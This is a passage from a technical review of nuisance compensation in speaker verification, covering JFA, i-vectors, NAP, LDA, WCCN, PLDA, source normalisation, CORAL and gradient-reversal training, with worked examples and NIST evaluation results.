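Putting the channel factors back lowered the 2008 EER by 0.26 percentage points, a relative drop of about 6%. But NIST's detection cost, which weighs misses and false alarms unequally, rose from 0.0176 to 0.0183. The combination also didn't beat ordinary JFA scoring, which discounts the channel term.

An SVM trained on the discarded part of a representation is a kind of probe, and this one clearly succeeded. The EER alone doesn't show how much of that success came from the voice. If some speakers used the same telephone for both calls, the telephone would also make their channel factors match, and the EER would fall below 50% even if the factors contained nothing about the voice.

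The split also left channel effects in the speaker factors. In *Front-End Factor Analysis for Speaker Verification*, Dehak, Kenny and colleagues (2011) applied WCCN to those factors to compensate for these effects.

### Why the channel part can identify a speaker

JFA assumes that the speaker and channel parts are independent, but they can still point in the same direction. Suppose both can shift the same coordinate, speakers with variance 1 and channels with variance 3, and a recording is shifted by 4. The most probable split assigns 1 to the speaker and 3 to the channel. If the whole shift comes from the speaker's voice, analysing each of that person's recordings separately will put about 3 in the channel part, which then helps to identify the speaker.

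In this example the channel part is always three times the speaker part, so once you know one, the other adds no information. Something similar may explain why the channel factors verified speakers at 20% but added little to the combined score.

The eigenvoices can also miss some differences between speakers. V can't have more useful columns than there are training speakers, and 300 columns span a tiny part of a space with 122,880 dimensions. Without Dz, a speaker difference outside that span can only go into the channel factors, x, or the noise. If the difference lies along an eigenchannel, much of it will end up in x.

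The choice of words also contributes to what JFA treats as channel variability. Kajarekar (2010), in *Across-phone variability and diagonal term in joint factor analysis for speaker recognition*, notes that JFA includes variation between speech sounds in this category. Two calls by one person contain different mixtures of sounds, which shifts the supervector even if the line is the same. The way someone pronounces particular sounds can also help identify the speaker, so a channel term that absorbs differences between sounds may absorb some of the speaker's identity too.

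A person's voice also changes from one occasion to another. In *Does Session Variability Compensation in Speaker Recognition Model Intrinsic Variation*, Shriberg, Kajarekar and Scheffer (2009) tested whether session compensation models these changes. To keep the channel almost constant, they recorded 15 men and 15 women from public speaking clubs in the same quiet room, using the same model of headset in the same position and the same telephone line. Each speaker visited twice, usually two to three weeks apart. The speakers conversed, gave interviews, read aloud and delivered speeches with low, normal or high vocal effort, in eight combinations of style and effort. Low effort meant being audible across a table but unintelligible to a listener 36 feet away.

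Shriberg and colleagues enrolled each speaker on one visit and tested on the other. Their system used a simplified form of JFA with 100 eigenchannels, trained on about 4,500 telephone sessions from NIST's 2004 evaluation. When style and effort matched between visits, compensation removed nearly all the errors in every condition except low effort, where it still helped considerably. There was almost no channel variation to correct, so the eigenchannels must have been modelling changes in the speakers themselves. The sample was small, with at most 120 true trials per condition, so the number of errors removed was modest.

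Compensation helped less when vocal effort changed between enrolment and test. It hardly helped when people enrolled by reading at normal effort and were tested reading at low effort. Shriberg and colleagues suggest that the training calls contained too little read speech. Eigenchannels learned from ordinary telephone conversations compensated much better for ordinary changes in a voice than for unusual ones.

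These changes probably overlap with differences between people. When someone speaks more quietly than usual, their voice vector may shift in much the same direction that separates a habitually quiet speaker from a loud one. Discounting that direction makes the person easier to recognise when they speak quietly, but it also makes the quiet and loud speakers harder to tell apart.

### One space for everything

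Dehak and colleagues give the channel-factor experiment as their reason for abandoning the split. They replaced the separate speaker and channel terms with a single one:

M = m + Tw.

T has 400 columns, so the i-vector, w, has 400 coordinates. T is trained like V, except that every recording is treated as coming from a different speaker. T therefore models the main differences between recordings, whatever their cause.

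To compute an i-vector, the system counts how many frames belong to each curve of the background model and adds up their deviations from the curve's centre. If N contains the counts, F the summed deviations and Σ the remaining variances, then

w = (I + TᵀΣ⁻¹NT)⁻¹TᵀΣ⁻¹F.

The identity matrix I comes from assuming that w has a standard normal distribution, and it pulls the estimate towards zero when there is little speech. With one curve, one coordinate, and T and Σ both equal to 1, the formula reduces to w = F/(1 + N). If the frames deviate by 2 on average, one frame gives w = 1 and nine frames give w = 1.8. So the length of an i-vector depends partly on the recording's duration, which is a property of the session.

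Dropping the split made more training data usable. For JFA, Dehak and colleagues needed speakers with at least five recordings. This excluded most of the Fisher collection of telephone calls, because few of its speakers had more than three. For T, they could use speakers with only two. On the 2008 test's English trials of female speakers, adding Fisher lowered the EER of one of their i-vector systems from 3.95% to 3.68%.

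Speaker and nuisance information remain mixed in w, so the system has to compensate for the nuisance afterwards. Because w has only 400 coordinates, WCCN doesn't need the special treatment it required for supervectors.

### NAP, LDA and WCCN on the same vectors

Dehak and colleagues compared NAP and WCCN with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which looks for directions v that maximise

(vᵀBv)/(vᵀSv),

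where B is the between-speaker covariance and S the within-speaker covariance. The solutions satisfy Bv = λSv, and λ is the ratio for that direction. LDA ranks the directions by λ and keeps as many as the engineer chooses. Like discriminant NAP, it therefore tends to spare the directions in which speakers differ.

If engineers keep all 400 directions, LDA only describes each i-vector along new axes, which are usually not at right angles. This changes the cosines between i-vectors but deletes no information, because multiplying by the inverse matrix restores the original i-vectors.

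The three methods used the same i-vectors and the same kind of SVM with cosine similarity. The results come from the English trials of female speakers in 2006.

| Compensation | Directions deleted out of 400 | EER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.29% |
| WCCN | 0 | 1.87% |
| LDA | 0 | 2.38% |
| LDA | 50 | 2.25% |
| LDA | 150 | 2.38% |
| LDA | 300 | 2.84% |
| NAP | 10 | 2.92% |
| NAP | 100 | 2.50% |
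| NAP | 200 | 2.29% |
| NAP | 250 | 2.19% |
| NAP | 300 | 2.83% |

WCCN cut the EER by 43% in relative terms, and full-dimensional LDA cut it by 28%. Both maps are invertible, so they deleted no directions and removed no information about the channel. A retrained linear probe could identify the channel as well as before.

Compensation rearranged the information the SVM received so that the channel had less influence on the score. It removed no information, because an invertible linear map never sends two different directions to the same one. The cosine does ignore a vector's length, but both systems used it, so that doesn't explain the improvement.

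Deleting directions helped up to a point. The EER fell until NAP had deleted 250 of the 400 directions, then rose from 2.19% to 2.83% when NAP deleted 50 more. In Dehak's results for trials in all languages, the EER was lowest, at 3.27%, with 200 directions deleted, and rose to 3.51% with 250 and 4.13% with 300. The last directions that NAP deleted evidently contained more useful speaker information than harmful session variation.

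Small differences in the table mean little, because an EER near 2% has a sampling error of at least 0.2 percentage points on these trials. Comparisons on the same trials are more precise than that, but the gap between 2.19% and 2.29% could easily be due to chance. The fall from 3.29% to 1.87% is much too large to be due to chance.

The ranking of WCCN above NAP is less certain, because the methods were trained on different data. Dehak and colleagues estimated WCCN only from NIST's 2004 and 2005 evaluations, but added the older Switchboard collections for NAP and LDA. They wanted many speakers for LDA, and for WCCN they wanted people who had called from both landlines and mobiles. WCCN may have done better partly because its training data was more like the 2006 test.

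### The 2008 test

WCCN helped much less in the 2008 evaluation than in the 2006 one. On the 2008 English trials of female speakers, Dehak and colleagues measured an EER of 5.33% without compensation and 4.73% with WCCN, a relative reduction of 11%, compared with 43% in 2006. For trials in all languages, the reduction fell from 49% to 13%.

They explain that a covariance estimated from the 2004 and 2005 data didn't suit the channels in 2008. The earlier result may also have looked better because they had chosen the training data by its performance on the 2006 test.

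Combining deletion with rescaling generalized better. Dehak and colleagues used LDA to reduce the i-vectors to 200 coordinates and then applied WCCN. The EER was slightly worse than with WCCN alone on the 2006 data, at 2.05%, but clearly better on the 2008 data, at 3.95%. One possible reason is that WCCN enlarges directions with small within-speaker variance, including some in which speakers hardly differ. If sessions vary more along those directions in new data, WCCN amplifies the variation, and LDA prevents this by deleting them first. LDA's larger training set could also explain the result.

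NAP followed by WCCN was less consistent. Compared with WCCN alone, deleting 150 directions first left the EER on the 2008 English trials at 4.73% but lowered the EER for all languages from 7.32% to 6.70%. Deletion can therefore improve verification on unfamiliar data, although the 2006 results show that error can fall substantially without it.

### Comparing vectors directly

The SVM turned out to be unnecessary. Dehak, Dehak and colleagues (2009), in *Support Vector Machines versus Fast Scoring in the Low-Dimensional Total Variability Space*, simply took the cosine between the enrolment and test i-vectors as the score, after compensation, and normalised it with zt-norm. On the 2008 English trials, with T now also trained on Fisher, the EERs were:

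| Scoring | Female speakers | Male speakers |
|---|---|---|
| JFA | 3.17% | 2.64% |
| Cosine after WCCN | 3.46% | 1.32% |
| Cosine after LDA and WCCN | 2.90% | 1.12% |
| Cosine after NAP and WCCN | 2.63% | 1.32% |

A system that did not separate speaker from channel inside the model could therefore do better than JFA if it compensated for channel effects afterwards. It also did better on short recordings. Dehak and colleagues reported that, with ten seconds of speech for both enrolment and test, the EER for English trials of female speakers fell from 16.01% with JFA to 12.19% with LDA, WCCN and cosine scoring. They found this hard to explain, because a smaller version of JFA with 400 factors in total also did worse than cosine scoring.

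In the 2009 paper, Dehak and colleagues attributed the cosine's success to channel effects that stretch i-vectors away from the origin, which linear methods can't correct. When they plotted five speakers' recordings after LDA and WCCN, each speaker's points formed a streak pointing outwards. Dividing each vector by its length collapsed the streaks.

### Modelling the nuisance in the score

Probabilistic LDA (PLDA) brings back JFA's idea of separate speaker and channel effects, but applies it to i-vectors. In its simplest form, it writes an i-vector as

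w = μ + s + e,

where μ is the overall mean, s is the same in all of one speaker's recordings and has covariance B, and e changes with each recording and has covariance S. To score two i-vectors, the system computes how likely they are as a pair if they share the same s, divides by how likely they are if each has its own, and takes the logarithm.

Consider a single direction with between-speaker variance B and within-speaker variance S, and let ρ = B/(B + S). This is the correlation between two recordings of one speaker along that direction. If a and b are the two recordings' values, measured from the mean in standard deviations, the score is

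−½ ln(1 − ρ²) + (ρab − ½ρ²(a² + b²))/(1 − ρ²).

Suppose one direction has B = 4 and S = 1, so that ρ = 0.8, and another has B = 1 and S = 9, so that ρ = 0.1.

| Values of a and b | Score when ρ = 0.8 | Score when ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| 1 and −1 | −3.49 | −0.11 |

A large difference between two vectors along the reliable direction is strong evidence that they come from different speakers. The same difference along the noisy direction hardly affects the score. PLDA doesn't change the vectors, so a probe for the channel would work as well on them as before. If the model assigned a direction no between-speaker variance, ρ would be zero and the direction would not affect the score, but it would still be present in the vector.

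These formulas assume that speaker and channel effects follow bell curves. Kenny (2010), in *Bayesian Speaker Verification with Heavy-Tailed Priors*, reported that this assumption works well but that heavy-tailed distributions work better. These give extreme values more probability, so an unusual recording distorts the comparison less. They also seemed to remove the need for score normalisation, on which JFA had depended heavily.

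Garcia-Romero and Espy-Wilson (2011), in *Analysis of i-vector length normalization in speaker recognition systems*, found a simpler remedy. They scaled each i-vector w to length 1, giving w/‖w‖, and then used the ordinary bell-curve model. On the telephone part of NIST's 2010 evaluation, this performed as well as the heavy-tailed systems. *Exploring some limits of Gaussian PLDA modeling for i-vector distributions* (2014) describes the usual procedure, which rescales the i-vectors to have equal variance in every direction before normalizing their length. It also notes that the bell-curve model is much faster to train and test.

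Unlike WCCN, length normalisation discards information. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), and their original lengths are lost. But length is only one number per i-vector, and the direction can still contain channel information. PLDA gives that remaining variation less weight in the score. Length normalisation followed by Gaussian PLDA became the standard way to compare i-vectors, and researchers later used it for x-vectors.

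## Language, gender and dataset as nuisances, 2009 to 2022

NAP, JFA and PLDA estimate nuisance variation from one collection of recordings and apply the estimate to another. Stolcke and colleagues found in 2007 that NAP worked best when the two collections matched. Later evaluations added interviews, room microphones and languages that the training data barely covered, and mismatch became a much bigger problem. Researchers also began to treat language, gender and the collection itself as nuisances. These are often the same in all of a speaker's recordings, so they may not appear in the within-speaker covariance.

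### Channels missing from the training data

NIST's 2008 evaluation mixed phone calls with interviews recorded over several microphones. Vaquero, Scheffer and Karajekar used its data to test JFA in *Impact of Prior Channel Information for Speaker Identification* (2009). They trained the background model and the eigenvoices on telephone calls and changed only the eigenchannels. They learned 100 eigenchannels from the phone calls of 301 speakers, 200 from calls that 96 speakers made in front of various microphones, and 50 from interviews with six speakers. The table gives the EER for each set and for all 350 eigenchannels together.

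| Enrolment, then test | No eigenchannels | Telephone | Microphone | Interview | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview, interview | 16.9% | 15.4% | 5.2% | 9.2% | 4.3% |
| Interview, phone call | 19.3% | 17.1% | 11.5% | 15.7% | 9.1% |
| Phone call, call over a microphone | 11.5% | 7.6% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| Phone call, phone call | 11.7% | 6.9% | 10.7% | 12.4% | 6.3% |

Telephone eigenchannels cut the EER by 41% when both recordings were phone calls, but by only 9% when both were interviews. Microphone eigenchannels cut it by 9% for phone calls and 69% for interviews. Vaquero and colleagues summarize this as an improvement of about 50% with matched data and no significant improvement without it.

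The microphone calls also helped with interviews more than the interview recordings did, probably because the calls came from 96 speakers and the interviews from six. Vaquero and colleagues suggest that the microphone matters more than whether the speaker is chatting or being interviewed.

Using all three sets together worked about as well as training 350 eigenchannels on the pooled recordings. With only 150 eigenchannels in total, pooling was better, at 9.1% against 10.2% for interviews followed by phone calls. The strongest directions in the three sets overlap, so combining small sets wastes some of the eigenchannels. Both methods need recordings from every kind of channel, and Vaquero (2012), in *Dataset shift in PLDA based speaker verification*, points out that engineers can't always get a large matched collection.

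### When each speaker has only one language

Engineers need recordings of the same person speaking at least two languages to learn how language affects a voice vector from within-speaker covariance. Such recordings are scarce. Ferrer and McLaren (2018) had 3,293 training speakers in *Joint PLDA for Simultaneous Modeling of Two Factors*, but only 495 had recordings in two languages.

If every speaker uses only one language, the language never changes unless the speaker does. Its effect then ends up in the between-speaker covariance, and LDA and PLDA treat it as evidence of identity. Glembek, Ma and colleagues (2014), in *Domain Adaptation via Within-Class Covariance Correction in I-Vector Based Speaker Recognition Systems*, describe the same problem for datasets. They split the total covariance into three parts:

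total = between speakers + between datasets + between sessions.

The middle part correctly counts as within-speaker variation when the same speakers appear in several datasets, but it counts as a difference between speakers when no speaker appears in more than one.

Suppose Ana and Ben call only from landlines, with vectors (4, 3, 0) and (3, 4, 0), while Eva and Finn call only from mobiles, with vectors (4, 3, 5) and (3, 4, 5). Each speaker's recordings are identical, so the within-speaker variance is zero in every direction. The between-speaker variance is 6.25 along the telephone coordinate but only 0.5 along the line from Ana to Ben, so the telephone looks like the best clue to who is speaking.

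Source normalisation corrects this by measuring each speaker from the average of their own source. Kanagasundaram, Dean and colleagues (2014), in *I-vector based Speaker Recognition Using Advanced Channel Compensation Techniques*, give the formulas that McLaren and van Leeuwen devised for telephone and microphone speech:

B = B_tel + B_mic, S = T − B.

B_tel describes how speakers' telephone averages scatter around the telephone mean, B_mic describes the same for microphones, and T is the total. LDA then uses B as the between-speaker covariance and S as the within-speaker covariance. In the example, with landlines and mobiles as the sources, the variance in B along the line from Ana to Ben is still 0.5, and the 6.25 along the telephone coordinate goes into S. These are the same values as when Ana and Ben each used both phones.

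Source normalisation assumes that the speakers in each source are alike on average. If the third coordinate depended on pitch instead of the telephone, and the first collection contained only men and the second only women, the arithmetic would be the same. The method would then discount pitch, even though pitch helps to tell these speakers apart. The vectors and labels don't show whether the difference between sources comes from the telephone or from the speakers.

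McLaren, Mandasari and van Leeuwen (2012) treated languages as sources in *Source normalization for language-independent speaker recognition using i-vectors*. Combined with WCCN and PLDA, this lowered the EER by 14% in multilingual tests without harming performance in English-only tests.

Glembek and colleagues instead added ten times the between-dataset covariance to the within-speaker covariance, so that LDA drops the directions in which datasets differ. In one task, the datasets were the Switchboard collections, which share no speakers, and the correction lowered the EER for women in NIST's 2010 evaluation from 9.94% to 5.04%. The other task used recordings sent over several noisy radio channels, so the same speakers appeared on many channels. The EER in that task only fell from 14.87% to 14.85%.

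The algebra predicts this pattern, although the two tasks also differ in other ways. The radio test used a channel that was missing from the training data. When Glembek and colleagues added the average of two hours of unlabelled speech from that channel to the set of dataset averages, the EER fell to 12.24%. The EER was 6.26% on channels the training data covered.

### Projecting out the collection

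Hagai Aronowitz of IBM applied NAP directly to differences between datasets in *Inter dataset variability compensation for speaker recognition* (2014). A later patent application, *Dataset Shift Compensation in Machine Learning* (2016), sets out the steps:

1. Divide the training recordings into uniform subsets, for example by collection and gender.
2. Average the i-vectors in each subset.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the averages differ.
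4. Project these directions out of all the i-vectors, including those for enrolment and test.
5. Train PLDA on the result.

Aronowitz divided Switchboard into 12 subsets by release and gender, and tested on 7,169 true trials and 408,956 impostor trials from NIST's 2010 evaluation. The matched training data, called Mixer, came from earlier NIST evaluations.

| PLDA training data | Treatment | EER |
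|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | None | 8.20% |
| Switchboard | Source normalisation | 5.33% |
| Switchboard | Centring on the 2010 data | 3.96% |
| Switchboard | Deleting the differences between subset averages | 3.75% |
| Mixer | None | 2.41% |
| Mixer | Deleting differences learned from Switchboard | 2.45% |
| Mixer | Deleting differences learned from both | 2.60% |

Deleting the directions in which Switchboard's own releases and genders differ cut the EER by 54% without using any Mixer recordings, so those directions must include much of the shift between Switchboard and the 2010 data. Just subtracting the averages of the 2010 recordings did nearly as well, so most of the loss in accuracy came from a change of mean.

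A shift matters even when it moves both vectors in a trial by the same amount, because PLDA measures each vector from the training mean and gives a higher score to two recordings that share an unusual value. For example, a new collection might shift every value up by 3 in the direction with ρ = 0.8 from the earlier PLDA example.

| Pair of values before the shift | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
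| −1 and −1 | 0.96 | 2.29 |
| 1 and 0 | −0.38 | 4.96 |

The worse match now has the higher score because its values lie further from the training mean. Centring the vectors on the new collection's mean restores the original scores. Deleting the direction also removes the shift, but it removes any information about the speaker in that direction too.

On the matched Mixer system, deletion slightly increased the error. Aronowitz concludes that the deleted subspace contained some speaker information and notes that its first direction corresponded to gender.

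If the deleted directions cover every difference between the subset averages, deleting them makes those averages equal. *LEACE* proves that no linear probe scored by a convex loss could then identify a recording's subset better than a constant guess. Aronowitz measured only verification errors, so he didn't test this directly. The guarantee would apply only to the development recordings, because a new collection's average could differ along a direction that he hadn't deleted.

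The subsets also differed in how their vectors varied, which a quadratic probe could detect. *Compensating Inter-Dataset Variability in PLDA Hyper-Parameters for Robust Speaker Recognition* (Aronowitz, 2014) extended the method to covariances. Aronowitz first rescaled the i-vectors so that the average within-speaker variance was 1 in every direction. He then took the leading eigenvectors of the average of Wᵢ², where Wᵢ is the within-speaker covariance of subset i, as the directions whose variance changed most between subsets. A direction with variances of 0.5 and 1.5 in two subsets has an average square of 1.25, compared with 1 for a direction whose variance is 1 in both.

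Deleting 50 of these directions as well as the differences in mean lowered the EER from 3.75% to 3.09%. On the Mixer system, deleting more than 50 caused a significant loss, which again suggests that the deleted directions contained speaker information. In *Inter dataset variability modeling for speaker recognition*, Aronowitz (2017) later kept those directions and added a correction to PLDA's within-speaker covariance, which worked better than deleting them.

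### Matching whole distributions

Correlation alignment, or CORAL, came from computer vision. Let C_old be the covariance of the labelled training vectors and C_new the covariance of unlabelled vectors from the new domain. CORAL replaces each centred training vector v with

v′ = C_new^(1/2) C_old^(−1/2) v.

The factor on the right gives the old vectors unit variance in every direction, and the next factor gives them the new covariance. If a coordinate has variance 4 in the old data and 9 in the new, and is uncorrelated with the others, CORAL multiplies it by 1.5. Engineers then retrain PLDA on the transformed vectors with the original speaker labels. The map is invertible when both covariances have full rank. CORAL doesn't change the enrolment and test vectors, so a probe would detect the language from them as well as before.

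*Speaker Verification in Mismatched Conditions with Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Alam, Bhattacharya and Kenny, 2018) tested this approach on NIST's 2016 evaluation, where the test languages differed from those in the development data. With i-vectors, it gave an EER of 12.11%, against 12.68% for a method that adapted PLDA instead. With x-vectors, it gave 8.93% and the PLDA method gave 8.91%, while combining the two gave 8.75%.

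Lin, Mak and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Nuisance-Attribute Networks for Domain Adaptation*, trained a network to remove differences in both mean and spread. They measured these differences by maximum mean discrepancy, which maps the vectors into a larger space of features and compares the averages there. With the quadratic kernel (xᵀy + c)², the discrepancy between two datasets is

D = 2c‖x̄ − ȳ‖² + ‖M_x − M_y‖²,

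where x̄ and ȳ are the means and M is the average of vvᵀ over a dataset's vectors v. For two channels with mean zero and standard deviations 1 and 3, the first term is zero but the second is (1 − 9)², or 64. Aronowitz's original method would leave these channels as they are, because their means agree.

Like NAP, the network subtracts part of each vector, giving

x̂ = x − g(f(x)),

where f compresses the vector to 20 numbers and g expands them again. Training minimises the discrepancy between datasets plus a penalty for changing the vectors. The penalty helps to retain information that has nothing to do with the domain. Lin and colleagues tested the network on the 2016 evaluation with subsets divided by gender and language.

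| Treatment | EER, i-vectors | EER, x-vectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.78% | 10.74% |
| Projecting out differences in mean | 12.17% | 11.24% |
| Nuisance-attribute network | 11.95% | 10.35% |

The projection that had halved Aronowitz's error rate helped i-vectors only a little here and made x-vectors worse. Lin and colleagues suggest that x-vectors may already be more robust to a change of domain, which would leave less room for improvement. Adding speaker labels to the network's training lowered the best EERs only slightly, to 11.61% and 10.28%.

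If the discrepancy were exactly zero, quadratic probes would fail for the same reason that linear probes fail when the means are equal. But the network only balances reducing discrepancy against limiting distortion, and Lin and colleagues do not report using a probe to test what remained.

### Keeping language in the model

Joint PLDA, which Ferrer and McLaren introduced, leaves language in the vectors and accounts for it in the score. It writes the vector of recording i as

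mᵢ = μ + Vy + Ux + z,

where y is the same in all of a speaker's recordings, x is the same in all recordings in one language, and z is what remains. Standard PLDA can use the same equation, but it draws a new x for every recording. It therefore can't represent the fact that thousands of strangers share a language.

To start the training, Ferrer and McLaren fit a PLDA model with languages in place of speakers and subtract the language effect. They then fit a second PLDA model to the speakers. In their tests, this starting point worked well enough that further training was unnecessary. Because the method estimates the language effect from what speakers of each language have in common, it doesn't require bilingual speakers. But like source normalisation, it can treat a real average difference between two groups of speakers as an effect of language.

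The system doesn't need language labels at test time. It calculates how likely the two vectors are if the languages are the same and if they are different, then averages these likelihoods, weighting them by the prior probability of each case. It does this for the hypothesis of one speaker and for that of two speakers, and takes the ratio of the results.

Consider one direction with variance 1 from speakers, 4 from languages and 1 from everything else. Standard PLDA trained only on monolingual speakers would take the between-speaker variance to be 5. With equal priors for same and different languages, the log scores are:

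| Two values, in standard deviations | Standard PLDA | Joint PLDA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2.41 | 0.53 |
| 1 and −1 | −4.41 | −0.34 |

Joint PLDA gives less weight to similarities between two recordings when a shared language could explain them, and less weight to differences when one person may have switched languages.

Ferrer and McLaren tested i-vectors on NIST telephone calls and on another bilingual collection recorded over seven microphones. When they kept only one language per training speaker, joint PLDA lowered the EER by 17% to 67% relative to standard PLDA. The gains were smaller when the bilingual speakers stayed in the training data. On the easiest microphones, the EER depended on very few errors, but a broader measure of score quality supported the same conclusion.

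They also tried tied PLDA, which has separate models for English and other languages but gives each speaker the same y in both. When each training speaker spoke only one language, it did much worse than standard PLDA, because the training data had no examples of how a voice changes between languages. In *A generalization of PLDA for joint modeling of speaker identity and multiple nuisance conditions* (2018), Ferrer and McLaren added acoustic conditions to joint PLDA. Modelling language and acoustic conditions together worked better than modelling either alone.

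### Gender in the 2021 evaluation

NIST's 2021 evaluation included trials that crossed languages but none that crossed genders. In *Analyzing speaker verification embedding extractors and back-ends under language and channel mismatch*, Silnova, Stafylakis and colleagues (2022) used this evaluation to compare nuisances. They took voice vectors from a 34-layer neural network, projected out a few directions and trained a single PLDA model on the resulting vectors. They repeated the comparison after fine-tuning the network on ten-second segments, longer than those in its original training.

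| Directions removed | EER, original network | EER, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.16% | 10.02% |
| Top two principal components | 10.07% | 9.94% |
| Gender | 9.71% | 8.51% |
| Language | 9.90% | 9.48% |
| Dataset | 10.12% | 9.58% |

Removing gender helped most, although gender doesn't change between a speaker's recordings and so isn't a nuisance in the usual sense. Removing the top two principal components, which Silnova and colleagues had expected to correspond to gender, had almost no effect. They write that they have no clear explanation for the gain from removing gender after fine-tuning.

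The design of the test probably contributed. Every impostor had the same gender as the true speaker, so gender could never help the system reject one, and deleting it did not reduce accuracy. It might do so in a bank, where some impostors would be of the other gender. PLDA trained on men and women together also scores two women as more alike because they share a gender, which can misrank pairs in the same way as the shifted collection. Neither the test design nor this scoring effect explains why removing gender lowered the EER by 1.51 percentage points after fine-tuning but by only 0.45 before it.

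Modelling language again worked better than removing it. Silnova and colleagues replaced the single PLDA model with separate ones for English, Cantonese and Mandarin, and weighted their scores by how well each model fitted the recordings. This lowered the EER from the original network's 10.16% to 8.76%, while projecting language out lowered it only to 9.90%. Using the three models and also removing gender lowered it to 8.38%.

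These figures don't measure whether gender, language or dataset could still be predicted from the projected vectors, and Silnova and colleagues did not report training a classifier to test this. If the gender direction was the line between the average male vector and the average female vector, deleting it would make the two averages equal, but the two groups could still differ in spread. Length normalisation, a nonlinear step later in the system, could also make the averages differ again.

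## Adversarial training against channel and language, 2015 to 2026

The methods described so far correct voice vectors after an encoder has computed them. Once encoders were neural networks, researchers could train the encoder itself to ignore nuisances. They either trained it on the same voices recorded under many conditions, or trained it against a classifier that learns to identify the channel or language.

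### X-vectors and augmentation

An x-vector network is trained to identify the speaker from a short stretch of speech, about three seconds on average. In the design from *X-vectors* (2018), by Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues, five layers process the frames. The fifth layer has 1,500 outputs, each of which depends on 15 neighbouring frames. A pooling layer takes the mean and standard deviation of each output over the recording, which gives 3,000 numbers regardless of the recording's length. Two layers of 512 units follow, and a final layer classifies the speaker as one of those in the training set. After training, engineers discard the last layers, use the 512 values computed directly after pooling as the x-vector, and compare x-vectors with PLDA.

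Unlike the matrix T behind i-vectors, an x-vector network learns from speaker labels, so encoding the channel doesn't help it classify speakers if the two are unrelated. But if each speaker uses only one phone throughout the training data, the phone helps identify the speaker, and the network will probably learn to use it.

Augmentation breaks this link by adding recordings of each voice under more conditions. Snyder and colleagues added two copies of every recording to the training data, each with one randomly chosen change, which could be several other people talking, music, assorted noises, or simulated room echo. They tested on the soundtracks of English videos and on Cantonese phone calls from NIST's 2016 evaluation. The table gives EERs.

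| Augmented training data | i-vector, videos | x-vector, videos | i-vector, Cantonese | x-vector, Cantonese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.29% | 9.40% | 9.23% | 8.00% |
| PLDA only | 8.64% | 7.56% | 8.92% | 7.45% |
| Encoder only | 8.89% | 7.19% | 9.20% | 6.29% |
| Both | 8.04% | 6.00% | 8.95% | 5.86% |

Augmenting the encoder's training data hardly helped i-vectors, because it gave the matrix T more kinds of variation to model. The x-vector network is trained to identify the same speaker in clean and noisy copies of a recording, so it learns to discount the noise. Adding real recordings of 1,191 celebrities then lowered the x-vector EER from 6.00% to 4.16% on videos, but only from 5.86% to 5.71% on Cantonese calls.

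### Gradient reversal

Engineers can add noise to a recording, but they can't easily change its language from Cantonese to English. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, proposed a method that needs only unlabelled examples from the new domain. Their network, developed for images, has three parts: an encoder with weights θ_f, a classifier for the main task with weights θ_y, and a domain classifier with weights θ_d. In speaker recognition, the main task is naming the speaker and the domain is the channel, language or collection.

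Write L_y for the speaker classifier's loss on labelled recordings and L_d for the domain classifier's loss on all recordings. The method looks for a saddle point of

E = L_y − λL_d,

where θ_f and θ_y minimise E while θ_d maximises it. With a learning rate μ, one training step is

θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y
θ_d ← θ_d − μ ∂L_d/∂θ_d
θ_f ← θ_f − μ(∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f).

Each classifier learns to reduce its own loss, but the minus sign before λ makes the encoder learn to increase the domain classifier's loss. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier implements this by passing values forward unchanged and multiplying the gradients coming back by −λ.

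Suppose the encoder outputs f = s + ac, where s depends on the speaker and c is −1 for a landline and +1 for a mobile. The domain classifier uses wf as the log-odds that a recording came from a mobile. For a mobile recording with s = 0 and a = w = 1, its logistic loss is 0.31, and the derivatives with respect to w and a are both −0.27. With a learning rate of μ = 0.1, the classifier raises w to 1.027. Ordinary training would also raise a to 1.027, making the type of phone easier to identify. Gradient reversal with λ = 1 lowers a to 0.973 instead.

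Suppose the phone also helps identify the training speakers, so that ∂L_y/∂a = −0.10. The encoder's total gradient is then −0.10 + 0.27λ, so a falls only if λ exceeds about 0.37. Below that, the encoder keeps strengthening the phone signal. Ganin and Lempitsky raised λ gradually from 0 to 1 because a domain classifier gives noisy gradients early in training. Their schedule reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through.

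### When the classifier is at chance

A domain classifier may fail only because it is too weak, though researchers often take its failure as a sign that the nuisance has gone. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give the extreme case of a family that contains only constant classifiers, which cannot tell any two domains apart. Similarly, under a convex loss, a linear classifier does no better than a constant one when two channels have equal means and unequal spreads.

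The classifier may also lag behind the encoder, whose features change at every step. Ganin and Lempitsky note that the classifier's loss measures the difference between domains only if the classifier is optimal for the current features. If the encoder in the example moves a from 1 to −1 while w is still 1, the classifier's loss on the mobile recording rises from 0.31 to 1.31, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. Yet a new classifier with w = −1 would identify the phone as well as the old one did before the change. Gradient reversal can therefore reward an encoder more for fooling the current classifier than for removing the signal.

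Luu, Bell and Renals (2019), in *Channel adversarial training for speaker verification and diarization*, trained a classifier to decide whether two clips came from the same recording. With randomly chosen pairs, the classifier could often answer by checking whether the speakers matched, which would teach the encoder to hide the speaker. To prevent this, they used only pairs of clips from the same speaker.

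### New collections and new languages

In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Domain Adversarial Training for Speaker Recognition*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2018) applied gradient reversal to already extracted i-vectors. They had speaker labels for Switchboard and tested on phone calls from NIST's 2010 evaluation. For adaptation, they used 25,640 older NIST calls without labels, in which each speaker used only one telephone number.

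| PLDA training data | EER |
|---|---|
| Labelled NIST calls, 2.8 numbers per speaker on average | 2.33% |
| Labelled NIST calls, one number per speaker | 9.35% |
| Labelled Switchboard calls | 5.66% |
| Switchboard after adversarial training with unlabelled NIST calls | 3.73% |

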